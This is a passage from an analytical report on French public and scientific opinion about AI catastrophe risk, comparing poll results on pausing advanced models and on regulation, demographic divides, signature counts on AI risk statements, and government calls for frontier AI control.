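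Americans answer similarly. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said this about competing with China. People rank competitiveness low on a list, but defend it when asked about the risk of losing it.

It is less clear why the French defended it more than the British. France has Mistral, a company that competes with the American leaders, so its public may see more to protect. The French are also exceptionally pessimistic about their economy, so falling further behind may have seemed more likely to them. Both explanations could hold even if the French are no less afraid of AI than the British.

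### Halting the most advanced models

When respondents in the September poll were asked about a halt, without any mention of national decline, French answers were similar to those in the other countries. In France, 48.3% wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models and 33.4% wanted to continue it for the benefits. Across the six countries, Молотов gives a range of 45.1% to 50.8% for a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% for continuing, and the German, British and American figures fall within those ranges.

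French support for a pause was at most 2.5 points lower than in any other country polled, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points. French support for continuing was at most 2.8 points higher than in any other country, a gap that chance could also just about produce. So the poll gives no good reason to think that the French were less willing than Germans, Britons or Americans to halt the most advanced AI.

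Each option included a reason, which makes the answers harder to interpret. The reason given for pausing was that AI is already advanced enough, and the reason given for continuing was that more powerful models promise great benefits for humanity. Someone content with today's chatbots could choose the pause without fearing AI, and someone who fears superintelligence but hopes it will cure a sick relative could choose either option.

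Support for a pause can change with the reason given for it, as a German poll from the same week shows. *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), from the Protestant news agency epd, describes a YouGov survey of 2,161 eligible voters between 11 and 14 September. In that survey, 64% supported a temporary halt to especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubted that the risks could be controlled, while 20% did not and 17% didn't know. In the six-country poll, which began two days later, at most 50.8% of Germans wanted a pause.

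The condition about experts is the most obvious explanation for the difference of at least 13 points. Respondents have to suppose that the danger is real before saying whether they would stop, so even someone who thinks the current warnings are overblown can say yes. The pollsters also used different panels, and one surveyed voters while the other surveyed all adults, but those differences seldom change a result by that much.

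On the common questionnaire, support for a pause was at most 2.5 points higher among Germans than among the French, and may have been lower. The gap between the German 64% and the French 48.3% is much larger, but those figures come from different questionnaires, so they don't show that Germans were far keener on a pause. In the 2023 AXA survey, 68% of the French wanted a pause, but the question and the pollster were different, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that support has fallen.

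In Britain, more people accepted falling behind than wanted a pause, while in France acceptance of falling behind was nearly 6 points lower than support for a pause. One possible reason is that most of the leading AI companies are American, so a halt to the most advanced models would hurt them more than it would hurt France. This explanation fits the finding that only 21% of the French trusted the United States to regulate AI, but it fits less well with their lukewarm support for enforcing rules on large technology companies.

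### Does wanting rules mean fearing a catastrophe?

Support for regulation is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction, because many want rules for other reasons. Bitkom found in November 2026 that 92% of Germans wanted an emergency off switch for all AI systems, while just under half feared that AI could wipe out humanity. At least 42% of Germans therefore wanted the switch without having that fear. A majority of Germans also saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, so many may have wanted the switch as a precaution on a technology they liked.

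Concern about jobs is one of the best-documented other reasons for supporting regulation. In Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, respondents considered different consequences of using AI at work and said how strictly governments should regulate it. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared without any extra profit for the firm, and it fell sharply when new jobs were also created. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the employment scenario changed answers across the political spectrum, including among supporters of the radical right. Fear of extinction cannot explain this variation, since the scenarios differed only in what happened to jobs and profits.

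British and American polls show a similar pattern. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported majority support for regulating AI companies closely, even if that slows development. Majorities also backed government-guaranteed retraining and an AI retraining tax on companies in general (53% each). AP-NORC found Americans about as likely to want their government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Commenting on Quinnipiac's September poll, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans.

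Spain is the clearest example of a country where support for regulation doesn't match fear of AI. Spaniards supported regulation more than Germans did and about as much as Americans did, but they were clearly less likely than the French or Americans to see a serious risk of extinction. Judged by support for regulation alone, they would have ranked among the most frightened publics in Europe.

A demand for a halt might seem closer to a fear of catastrophe, but the September poll gives little sign of that at the level of countries. According to Молотов, the share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55% to 65% across the six publics, while support for a pause varied by less than 6 points. (The 55% must belong to Germany or Spain, so the Germans were at most about 7 points less worried than the French. Bitkom's later figure had suggested a gap of about 12.)

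Social Europe's article on the nine-country survey concluded that people want "rules, not bans". It argued that English speakers want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while continental Europeans want guardrails around one they have yet to judge. This fits the British and French answers on regulation reasonably well. It fits the September poll less well, because at least 45% of respondents in each of the six countries wanted a pause, which goes well beyond guardrails. Perhaps the warnings hardened opinion, or perhaps people who ask for guardrails will also accept a pause when a pollster offers it.

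In France, 62.3% of adults see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and 48.3% want a suspension. The share who do both is therefore between 10.6% (62.3 + 48.3 − 100) and 48.3%. It is probably much nearer the top, but we can't tell from these totals. At least 14% (62.3 − 48.3) see such a risk and still did not choose a suspension, so counting only supporters of a pause as worried would miss them. Some of them may doubt that China would stop, and others may think that more research is the way to make AI safe.

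## Who in France doubts the danger

Few people in any large French group dismiss the danger of AI outright. In the September 2026 poll, only 6.3% of French adults saw no risk that AI destroys humanity. Even if all of them were men, they would make up 13% of French men. So outright dismissal can be the majority view only in a group smaller than about an eighth of the adult population. Company heads, senior engineers and newspaper columnists are few enough to form such a group, which may be why France's reputation differs so much from its survey answers.

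It is harder to tell who has milder doubts. Levy reports how French answers about a pause, falling behind and the sincerity of warnings vary by age, sex or vote, but he gives no such breakdown for the extinction question. Other evidence comes from polls taken only in France, which were mostly about jobs, products and AI in general.

### What French pollsters have asked

The poll question closest to loss of control is also the oldest. It comes from *Notoriété et image de l’Intelligence Artificielle auprès des Français et des salariés* (2018), which the French industry group Impact AI commissioned in October 2018 from Ifop, a major French polling firm. Ifop found that 63% of adults trusted AI. It asked the other 37% for the main reason they did not, and 18% of them chose the fear that AI will surpass human intelligence, compared with 32% who chose job losses and 28% who chose threats to privacy.

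Those 18% amount to about 7% of all adults. The share with that fear was probably higher, because respondents could give only one reason and Ifop didn't ask people who trusted AI. But hardly anyone raised the danger unprompted. When Ifop asked people who had heard of AI what they knew about it, 1% described something dangerous or frightening, and 4% said it could eventually replace human beings.

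The poll question that comes closest to asking about catastrophe dates from April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. For *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), commissioned by the news magazine Le Point, Cluster17 asked whether AI was progress for humanity, a danger for humanity, both or neither. Only 8% called it progress alone, while 28% called it a danger alone and 51% said both. Respondents could have taken "a danger for humanity" to mean mass unemployment as easily as extinction, so the 79% who saw some danger did not necessarily fear an AI catastrophe.

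Other polls are further from the subject:

- Talan, a consulting firm, paid for a yearly survey that began with Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2023). Ifop asked people whether they personally had fears about the emergence of generative AI, without saying what there was to fear. The third round is Ifop's *Les Français et les IA génératives* (2025).
- Lévy, Reich and Ollivier (2023), in *L’intelligence artificielle dans le monde du travail*, a study by the pollster Toluna Harris, asked people aged 18 to 65 about AI at work. They also asked about ethical worries, but the ones they listed were fake news, privacy and copyright.
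- Le Point also paid for Cluster17's *Rapport des Français à robotisation et à l'IA* (2023), which covered jobs and robot surgeons, and for Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), which asked whether AI was progress or a threat.
- The northern region of Hauts-de-France paid for a poll by the firm Elabe in June 2026. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) describes its results on use and regulation, and Xinhua's Chinese-language service adds that 54% saw AI first as a threat and 45% first as an opportunity.

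| Interviews | Pollster and client | Sample | Question | Worried | Not worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Ifop for Impact AI | 1,004 | Do you trust AI? | 37% | 63% |
| April 2023 | Cluster17 for Le Point | 2,242 | Progress or danger for humanity? | 28% danger, 51% both | 8% progress, 6% neither |
| May 2023 | Ifop for Talan | 1,008 | Any fears about generative AI? | 68% | 32% |
| June 2023 | Toluna Harris | 1,000 (aged 18–65) | Opportunity or danger for the world of work? | 51% | 37% opportunity, 12% neither |
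| March 2024 | Ifop for Talan | 1,103 | Any fears about generative AI? | 79% | 21% |
| February 2025 | Cluster17 for Le Point | About 1,540 | Progress or threat? | 25% | 49% progress, 26% neither |
| March 2025 | Ifop for Talan | 1,100 | Any fears about generative AI? | 76% | 24% |
| June 2026 | Elabe for Hauts-de-France | 1,503 | First a threat or an opportunity? | 54% | 45% |

### Has French worry grown?

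The share of respondents who described AI as progress rose from 8% in Cluster17's 2023 survey to 49% in its 2025 survey, mostly because the answer options changed. In 2023, half the sample chose "both" progress and danger. Cluster17 dropped that option in 2025, so people who saw both had to choose one or say "neither".

Even so, people may have become less worried. The 28% who called AI only a danger in 2023 had no reason to change their answer when the "both" option disappeared, and some of those who had chosen "both" should have joined them. The worried share should therefore have risen, but it fell to 25%. This is weak evidence, because the wording also changed from "a danger for humanity" to "a threat".

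Cluster17's question on regulation is a better guide because it had the same options both times. The share who wanted to let AI develop freely rose from 6% to 14%, while the share who wanted to regulate it fell from 80% to 74%. The margins of error for those changes are about 2 and 3 points, so both are probably real. The share who wanted to prevent AI's development fell from 8% to 5%. American concern about extinction also dipped during those two years, so this softening was not limited to France.

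In the Talan series, by contrast, fears rose by 11 points between 2023 and 2024, then stayed about level. Part of that rise came from people learning that the technology existed. The share who had never heard of generative AI fell from 29% to 22%, and then to 14% in 2025.

The French had probably become more negative about AI by June 2026. In February 2025, 34% of respondents saw AI as a threat, excluding those who answered "neither", compared with 55% of those who gave Elabe an opinion. The pollsters were different, and "opportunity" may be harder to agree with than "progress", but a 21-point change is large. Boursorama's *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois mais reste une "menace"* (2026) put the result in its headline three months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The public was therefore already wary of AI before the September warnings, although Elabe's respondents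 may have been thinking of their jobs.

### Graduates and voters

Cluster17's analysts saw the April 2023 results as a sign of a divide between an optimistic elite and a more pessimistic working-class France. Among people without the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam, 41% called AI only a danger, compared with 11% of those with at least five years of higher education. But the divide nearly disappears if we also count the people who said "both".

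| Group, April 2023 | Danger only | Both | Total who saw a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baccalauréat | 41% | 35% | 76% |
| Five or more years of higher education | 11% | 63% | 74% |
| Aged 18–24 | 17% | 64% | 81% |
| Aged 75 and over | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Voted for Emmanuel Macron in 2022 | 19% | 55% | 74% |
| Voted for Jean-Luc Mélenchon (radical left) | 23% | 58% | 81% |
| Voted for Marine Le Pen (far right) | 44% | 38% | 82% |
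| All adults | 28% | 51% | 79% |

(The totals are sums of Cluster17's rounded figures.)

Graduates and people who left school early were about equally likely to see a danger, but they differed in whether they also saw progress. Cluster17 also sorts the French into 16 ideological families. Even in the least worried family, the well-off and economically liberal "Libéraux", 69% saw a danger. Some respondents probably chose "both" to avoid committing themselves, so these totals may hide differences in how seriously people took the danger.

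The differences reappeared in 2025, when respondents could no longer answer "both." Among people without the baccalauréat, 37% called AI a threat, compared with 15% of those with five or more years of higher education. Among people who had voted for Macron's party, Renaissance, in the 2024 European election, 10% called it a threat and 70% called it progress. Among voters for Mélenchon's party, La France insoumise, 35% gave each answer. Even if each of those two voter groups had only 100 people, the margin of error for the 25-point gap on "threat" would be about 11 points.

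Highly educated Macron voters are therefore the most likely source of the French reputation for worrying less about AI catastrophe. They also share the government's priorities. 56% of Renaissance voters wanted France to put AI first, while 73% of the French thought other sectors deserved investment more.

But most of Macron's supporters wanted AI regulated. In a May 2023 Ifop poll, 68% of the French were in favour of states setting binding rules on the use of generative AI. Support was highest among sympathisers of the president's camp, at 85%, compared with 77% on the left, 66% on the far right and 55% among people close to no party. In September 2026, 50.6% of voters for Ensemble, Macron's alliance, wanted to suspend the most advanced models, slightly more than in the population as a whole. Either these voters had grown more worried since 2025, or many of them like current AI but don't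 want a much more powerful one.

Voters further to the right were more likely to oppose AI rules outright. In 2025, 24% of voters for the conservative Les Républicains and 32% of those for the far-right party Reconquête wanted AI to develop freely, compared with 16% of Renaissance voters and 5% to 8% of voters for the three main left-wing parties. Reconquête is a small party, so its figure is rough.

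In Ifop's 2023 poll, people with more education were more likely to fear generative AI. Among those educated beyond the baccalauréat, 76% had fears about it, compared with 61% of those who had not reached that level. Lack of awareness partly explains this gap, since 41% of the less educated group had never heard of generative AI. Of the 7% of adults who said they had no fears at all, roughly three-quarters had never heard of it before the interview.

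By 2025 the pattern had nearly disappeared, with 81% of people with higher degrees and 77% of those with few or no qualifications reporting fears. Fears were also common among supporters of every party, ranging from 71% for Le Pen's Rassemblement national to 87% for Les Républicains. Doubters were a minority in all these groups, but a "little" fear of chatbots is very different from believing that AI could kill everyone.

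Fear and support for rules overlap only partly. Of the people who told Ifop in 2023 that they had no fears, 44% still wanted binding rules. In Elabe's poll, the apparent level of support depends on how the compromise option is counted. Strong rules were favored by 46%, even if they slowed innovation, while 43% preferred rules that keep a balance with innovation. Counting only the first group would suggest that most of the French oppose strict regulation, but the two groups together would suggest that nearly nine in ten want to regulate AI.

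### Men, women and regular users

The clearest divide in the September 2026 poll is between men and women. Half of men (50.3%) would not accept falling behind at all for the sake of safer AI, compared with 31% of women. The poll included about 1,000 people of each sex, so the margin of error for that 19-point gap is about 4 points.

That question measures how much people care about France's position as well as how much they fear AI. In the Harris survey, 53% of working-age adults thought AI endangered France's place in the world economy, because the country could come to depend on the United States and China. A man who doesn't want France to fall behind may therefore be worried about American and Chinese AI.

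Men and women differ less on questions that ask more directly about fear. Ifop found in 2025 that 73% of men and 79% of women had fears about generative AI, a gap barely larger than the margin of error. In Cluster17's survey that year, 22% of men and 29% of women called AI a threat. The gap was wider when the firm asked in 2023 about surgery by a robot, which 53% of men but only 32% of women would accept. Men may be more willing to accept new technology and its risks.

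Social Europe reports that men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries of the Mandate survey, and suggests that women may suffer more from faked images and harassment. If men are the main doubters in France, they probably are in Britain and America too, so the gender gap can't explain a difference between countries.

People who use AI are somewhat less likely to fear it. In March 2025, 67% of those who used generative AI had fears, compared with 81% of those who didn't. Even among people who used it very often, 59% had fears. We can't tell from this whether using AI calms people or frightened people avoid it.

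Using AI and thinking well of it does not seem to remove young adults' fears. In the September 2026 poll, only 4.8% of people aged 18 to 24 never used AI, yet 55.3% wanted companies to pause work on making it more powerful, the highest share of any age group. In 2025, they were the age group most likely to describe AI as progress (58%), but 73% of them told Ifop that they had fears.

### How much of this is noise?

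Some of these groups are small. People aged 18 to 24 make up roughly a tenth of French adults, so about 200 of the 2,094 respondents were probably that age. For their 55.3% support for a pause, the margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.553 × 0.447 / 200 ) = 1.96 × 0.0352 ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points. The true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 62%. Lévy and colleagues print almost the same margin for 200 interviews, 7.1 points, in the table that accompanies their own poll.

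Comparing the young with everyone else requires taking them out of the national total. If 200 young people averaged 55.3% and the whole sample averaged 48.3%, the other 1,894 people averaged 47.6%. The gap of 7.7 points is only just larger than its margin of error of 7.2 points. Levy also singled out this age group because its figure was the highest. With six age groups, the probability that at least one differs from the rest by more than its margin through chance alone is about one in four.

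The calculation therefore doesn't establish that young French people support a pause more than their elders do, but it makes it very unlikely that they support it less. The second result is more useful here, because if young people were enthusiastic users who dismissed the danger, their support for a pause would have been much lower.

Differences between voters are just as fragile:

| Voted for | Wanted a pause | Gap with Nouveau Front populaire | Margin of error with 300 people per group | With 400 per group |
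|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouveau Front populaire (left-wing alliance) | 55.8% | – | – | – |
| Ensemble | 50.6% | 5.2 | ±8.0 | ±6.9 |
| Rassemblement national | 48.4% | 7.4 | ±8.0 | ±6.9 |

(Support for a pause comes from Levy. The group sizes are assumptions, and gaps and margins are in percentage points.)

Left-wing voters may well want a pause more than far-right voters do, but the gap is about as large as chance could produce. Chance could easily explain the gaps between Ensemble and either the left or the Rassemblement national. All three blocs supported a pause at least as much as the country as a whole, so support must have been lower among people who voted for other parties or didn't vote. Those people may just have been more undecided, since 18.3% of the French chose neither the pause nor continued development.

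These results make a partisan explanation of French doubt unlikely. In the United States, worry about extinction has split along party lines since 2023. In France, support for halting the most advanced AI differed by at most 7.4 points between the president's supporters, the left and the far right, and about half or more of each group supported a halt.

### Doubting the danger or doubting the people who warn

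Much of the French scepticism in the press rests on the argument that American companies profit from fear of AI. This argument is about the people giving the warnings, and it can be true even if the danger is real.

Public First asked about motives separately. In France, 49.2% thought that people inside the AI laboratories were giving their warnings in good faith, 25.4% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy, and 25.4% chose neither answer. The marketing theory dominates French commentary on the subject, but about twice as many French respondents thought the warnings were sincere.

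People who suspect the companies are seldom certain that AI is safe. Only 6.3% of French adults ruled out any risk to humanity, so at least 19.1% (25.4 − 6.3), or three-quarters of those who suspected that the warnings were marketing, did not rule out the danger. At least 13.1% (62.3 − 49.2) saw a moderate risk or worse but did not say that the people who warn of it are sincere. Some of this group presumably distrust the companies enough to expect them to build something dangerous.

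Suspicion was strongest among people aged 25 to 34, of whom 34.2% saw a marketing ploy. The gap between them and everyone else is too large to be noise. Even if only 200 respondents were that age, the gap would be nearly 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7. With 300, which is closer to their share of the population, it would be about 10 points, with a margin under 6.

Two older polls also found this age group relatively relaxed. In April 2023, 12% of them wanted AI to develop freely, twice the national figure and the most of any age group. In March 2025, 62% had fears about generative AI, the lowest share of any age group and 14 points below the average. But they were slightly more fearful than average in Ifop's 2023 survey, and no less likely than other people to call AI a threat in February 2025. At most, doubt is more common in this age group, and the doubters are still a minority.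 This is possibly because people starting their careers hear more sales talk about AI than students or pensioners do, and have learned to discount it.

Levy reports the answer on sincerity only for France, so a quarter could be high or low by international standards. A comparison with the United States would be especially useful because the two publics gave such similar answers on the danger itself. If far fewer Americans suspected marketing, the French would be more sceptical after all, but of the AI companies rather than of the danger.

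## Counting French signatures on AI risk statements

In May 2023, very few scientists in France signed the best-known warning about extinction from AI, and they signed it less often than their peers abroad. Two years later, academics in France signed a broader call for limits on AI about as often as academics in Germany and Britain did. The difference between the two statements probably has more to do with whom the organisers contacted than with what French scientists believe.

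### What the signers agreed to

Four international statements on AI risk have drawn the most attention. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), and the last, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Between them came the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris, is one of the two lead organisers of the Red Lines call.

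| Text | Date | What signers ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Red Lines call | September 2025 | An international agreement, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do or be used for |
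| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

Only the extinction statement commits a signer to the view that AI catastrophe is a serious possibility. The pause letter covers propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control of civilisation. The Red Lines call covers engineered pandemics, disinformation, unemployment and human rights, and its organisers don't ask signers to endorse any particular red line. A French sociologist who thinks the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd could still sign it out of concern about mass surveillance.

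Even a call for a ban can be interpreted in different ways. According to The Decoder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as ruling out only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. When employees of American AI laboratories called for a slowdown in July 2026, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

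The pause letter and the superintelligence statement are poorly suited to comparing countries. The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures for the pause letter but does not break them down by country. For the superintelligence statement, Zvi reported 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, the statement's own page has shown 71,390, and the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015. These counts are probably from different dates. Anyone can sign, so a breakdown by country would mostly measure how far the campaign had spread in each one. The prominent names at the top of the superintelligence statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. They were chosen to impress English speakers, and none of them works in France.

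### The names on the other two lists

The other two lists include affiliations, so we can count signers by the country where they work. The table counts people at universities and public research bodies. For the extinction statement, it counts only those among the several hundred names that appear before the page's "Show More" button.

| Signers by country of workplace | France | Germany | Britain | US |
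|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, AI scientists | 3 | 8 | about 23 | about 60 |
| Extinction statement, all fields | 6 | 15 | about 45 | about 180 |
| Red Lines call, all fields | about 17 | about 18 | about 20 | about 45 |

(The Center for AI Safety decided who counted as an AI scientist. The Red Lines figures leave out the prominent names on the campaign's front page.)

Six people in France signed the extinction statement. The best known is Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for methods of automatically checking that computer systems behave as intended. Three are listed as AI scientists: Simon Thorpe, a neuroscientist in Toulouse; Mounîm El-Yacoubi of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris; and Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University. The other two are J. Mark Cock, a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and Franck Varenne,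 a philosopher at Rouen.

The Red Lines call attracted better-known French people. Seven of the roughly 65 prominent names on its front page are French, compared with four British names and at most two German ones:

- Sifakis, again
- Jean Jouzel, a climate scientist and former vice-chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
- Brice Lalonde, a former environment minister
- Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University
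- Thibaut Bruttin, who heads Reporters Without Borders
- Nicolas Miailhe, founder of The Future Society, a think tank on AI policy
- Segerie of CeSIA

Under *Individual Signatories*, the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Rufin VanRullen, who studies brains and neural networks at the CNRS, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, and Olivier Grisel, a core developer of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Yann Bonnet, who co-wrote the Villani report that shaped France's first national AI strategy, also signed. France and Germany each have two members of the European Parliament on the list. The French members are David Cormand, a Green, and Christophe Gomart, a conservative.

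The ratio of British to French academics among the signatories fell from more than 7 to 1 on the first text to about 1.2 to 1 on the second. Scientific opinion in the two countries can't have converged that much in 28 months. The most obvious explanation is that a French group helped to organise the second text but not the first. The second text's broader wording and two more years of progress in AI may also have contributed.

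The effect of recruitment is even clearer in the extinction statement. The University of Toronto, where Hinton is based, supplied 15 of the names, more than twice as many as all of France. Many of the Toronto names appear next to each other, as they would if colleagues had passed the statement around. The German figure depends on similar clusters. Five of the eight AI scientists who signed from Germany work at universities in Aachen or Freiburg, and without them Germany would have three, the same as France.

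Forged signatures are probably a smaller problem. Staff at the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and the Red Lines team reviews every submission.

### Decisions that change the count

Counting signers by workplace is practical because the lists give affiliations rather than nationalities, but it produces some odd results. Sifakis, who grew up in Greece, and Thorpe, who trained at Oxford, both count as French. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent signers, was born in Paris but counts as Canadian because he works in Montreal. Jean-Claude Latombe, a French roboticist, counts as American because he made his career at Stanford.

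If we counted by nationality, the French total for the extinction statement would rise, perhaps doubling, because several French researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed it. But we would have to guess nationality from names, which is unreliable here because many people with French names are from Quebec, Belgium or Switzerland. Counting by nationality would also add LeCun to the French scientists who didn't sign, although he spent most of his career in the United States.

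Company staff are a bigger problem for the British figure. Dozens of DeepMind employees signed the extinction statement, and the company is based in London but has offices elsewhere, including Paris. Counting them all under Britain would greatly widen the gap with France. The table leaves them out, which probably understates how many people working in Britain signed.

The count also depends on which fields are included. The Center for AI Safety listed Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures" despite his Turing Award in computing, so the first row of the table omits him. Of the seven French public figures on the front page of the Red Lines call, only Sifakis and Devillers are computer scientists, so a count meant to show whether French experts fear AI would include two people rather than seven.

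Organisers also differ on who should sign. The Red Lines form is meant for people "of significant standing or achievement", but the published list includes French schoolteachers, a firefighter from the Pyrenees, a banker and an IT technician from Quimper. Counting them would put France well ahead of Germany, though that lead would mostly reflect French campaigners sharing the link.

A text in English may also discourage some people from signing. The Future of Life Institute translated its pause letter into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not into German. The language probably matters little to AI researchers, who publish in English, and more to politicians, artists and trade unionists.

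Automated counting introduces further errors. Searching the extinction statement for "Paris" misses El-Yacoubi, whose institution is misspelled "Institut Polytechnique de Oaris", and searching for "French" returns Angie French, a marketing scientist at Meta.

### From counts to rates

Countries with more scientists will usually supply more signatures, so a fair comparison needs a rate:

rate = signers ÷ people who could have signed

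For AI scientists, a reasonable denominator for each country is the number of authors at a large machine-learning conference, such as NeurIPS, who list an affiliation with a university or public laboratory there. The signers counted should come from the same population. Thorpe, for example, should count only if neuroscientists like him are among the conference authors.

Small counts are also very uncertain. Suppose each scientist in a country has the same small chance of signing. The number who actually sign will then vary by luck, just as a poll result does. If *k* people signed, the expected number, with 95% confidence, is roughly between

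(√*k* − 0.98)² and (√(*k* + 1) + 0.98)²

For 10 signatures, the lower bound is (√10 − 0.98)² ≈ 4.8 and the upper bound is (√11 + 0.98)² ≈ 18.5. Ten signatures are therefore compatible with a true level from about 5 to about 18.

The next table applies this method to the AI scientists who signed the extinction statement. Its numbers of conference authors are round figures chosen to illustrate the method, not measurements.

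| | France | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 3 | 8 | 23 |
| Assumed number of authors | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Signers per 1,000 authors | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 95% range per 1,000 | 1 to 15 | 4 to 18 | 12 to 29 |

With these denominators, the difference between France and Germany could easily be due to chance. If scientists in both countries were equally likely to sign, France would supply three or fewer of their 11 combined signatures about three times in ten. The difference between France and Britain is much harder to explain by chance, since under the same assumption France would supply three or fewer of their 26 combined signatures only about one time in 90.

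Real author counts would change these rates but are unlikely to remove the gap with Britain. Britain would need almost eight times as many AI academics as France for the two rates to be equal. If it had three times as many, and academics in both countries were equally likely to sign, France would supply three or fewer signatures about one time in 12, so chance could plausibly explain the gap.

Across all fields, France has 6 signers and Germany has 15. If both countries had the same number of potential signers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in 13. The gap is even less surprising because Germany has more people and more academics than France.

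These calculations assume that each signature was an independent decision, but the clusters show that many weren't. In the Red Lines list, three Heidelberg professors appear in a row, and one of them teaches Slavic studies. If one enthusiast persuades four colleagues, the five signatures contain little more information than one. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, including for the gap between France and Britain.

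### Why a missing signature proves little

Suppose half of a country's AI researchers agree with the extinction statement, but only 2% of those who agree sign it, because the others never hear of it, dislike petitions or have an employer who is wary of such statements. Then 1% of all researchers sign. If only a quarter agreed but 4% of them signed, the total would still be 1%, so we can't tell from a low count whether few researchers agree or few of those who agree sign.

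A single missing name is even less informative. In the first case, a researcher we know nothing about has a 50% chance of disagreeing. Learning that she didn't sign raises that chance to 50.5%, because 50 of every 99 non-signers disagree.

The same is true of the public. In the September 2026 poll, 48.3% of French adults, about 26 million people, wanted to suspend development of the most advanced models. The superintelligence statement has at most 134,015 signatures worldwide. Even if all the signatories were French, only about one in 190 of those who want a suspension would have signed. The two demands differ somewhat, but not enough to explain that ratio.

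Employers may explain part of the French shortfall in 2023. Meta has run an AI laboratory in Paris since 2015, and LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, was the most famous opponent of warnings about AI catastrophe. Only two of the extinction statement's signers listed before "Show More" work for Meta, while dozens work for DeepMind. The table leaves out company staff, but academics who collaborate with Meta, or hope to work there, may also have been reluctant to sign.

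A general French dislike of signing texts about AI seems an unlikely explanation. In 2 runs of 12 consecutive names on the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI that isn't a warning of catastrophe, 6 people list a French institution and 3 list a German one. This is only a hint, because 24 names are very few and France has an unusually large number of mathematicians. But French academics evidently do sign such texts when the subject is close to their work and they receive the link.

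Open disagreement is much better evidence of scepticism than a missing signature. LeCun, Mensch and the government's AI Commission have all argued publicly against the warnings. Other French critics have answered the Commission, and some French people work or campaign full time on the danger. Besides Segerie, these include Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and Maxime Fournes, who chairs Pause IA. Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher with a popular YouTube channel called Monsieur Phi, also signed the Red Lines call. The sceptics hold more powerful positions, which helps to explain why foreign observers notice them first. But each side consists of a few people with the strongest views, so we can't infer from them what a typical French researcher thinks.

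A survey of AI researchers would show whether French researchers worry less better than any list of signatures could, because it would ask everyone the same question, including people who never sign anything. Large surveys usually report results for the whole field or for broad regions, and few would have enough French respondents to report on France separately. If 3% of the 2,800 researchers in a survey worked in France, the French sample would be 84 people, and the margin of error for a result near 50% would be almost 11 points. Detecting a 10-point gap between France and Germany would take roughly 200 respondents in each country, and detecting it reliably would take more. As in polls of the public, the comparison would also be skewed if worried people were more willing to answer in one country than in the other.

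### What governments sign

Leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, but France did not. The signatories warned that the most advanced models pose serious risks to safety and security. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they wanted mandatory testing and would consider an international oversight body. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible but said it shouldn't be mistaken for opposition. Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China hadn't signed either.

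Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting at which six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies agreed to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Macron said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security", a clear change of tone from the Paris summit of February 2025. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA complained that the text is too weak.

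The Paris Call first describes the economic, scientific and social progress that AI can bring, then turns to protecting citizens, businesses and institutions. This is the language of security policy, which a government can adopt without holding any view on extinction. The text also cites the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, although France was not on that call's list when it launched.

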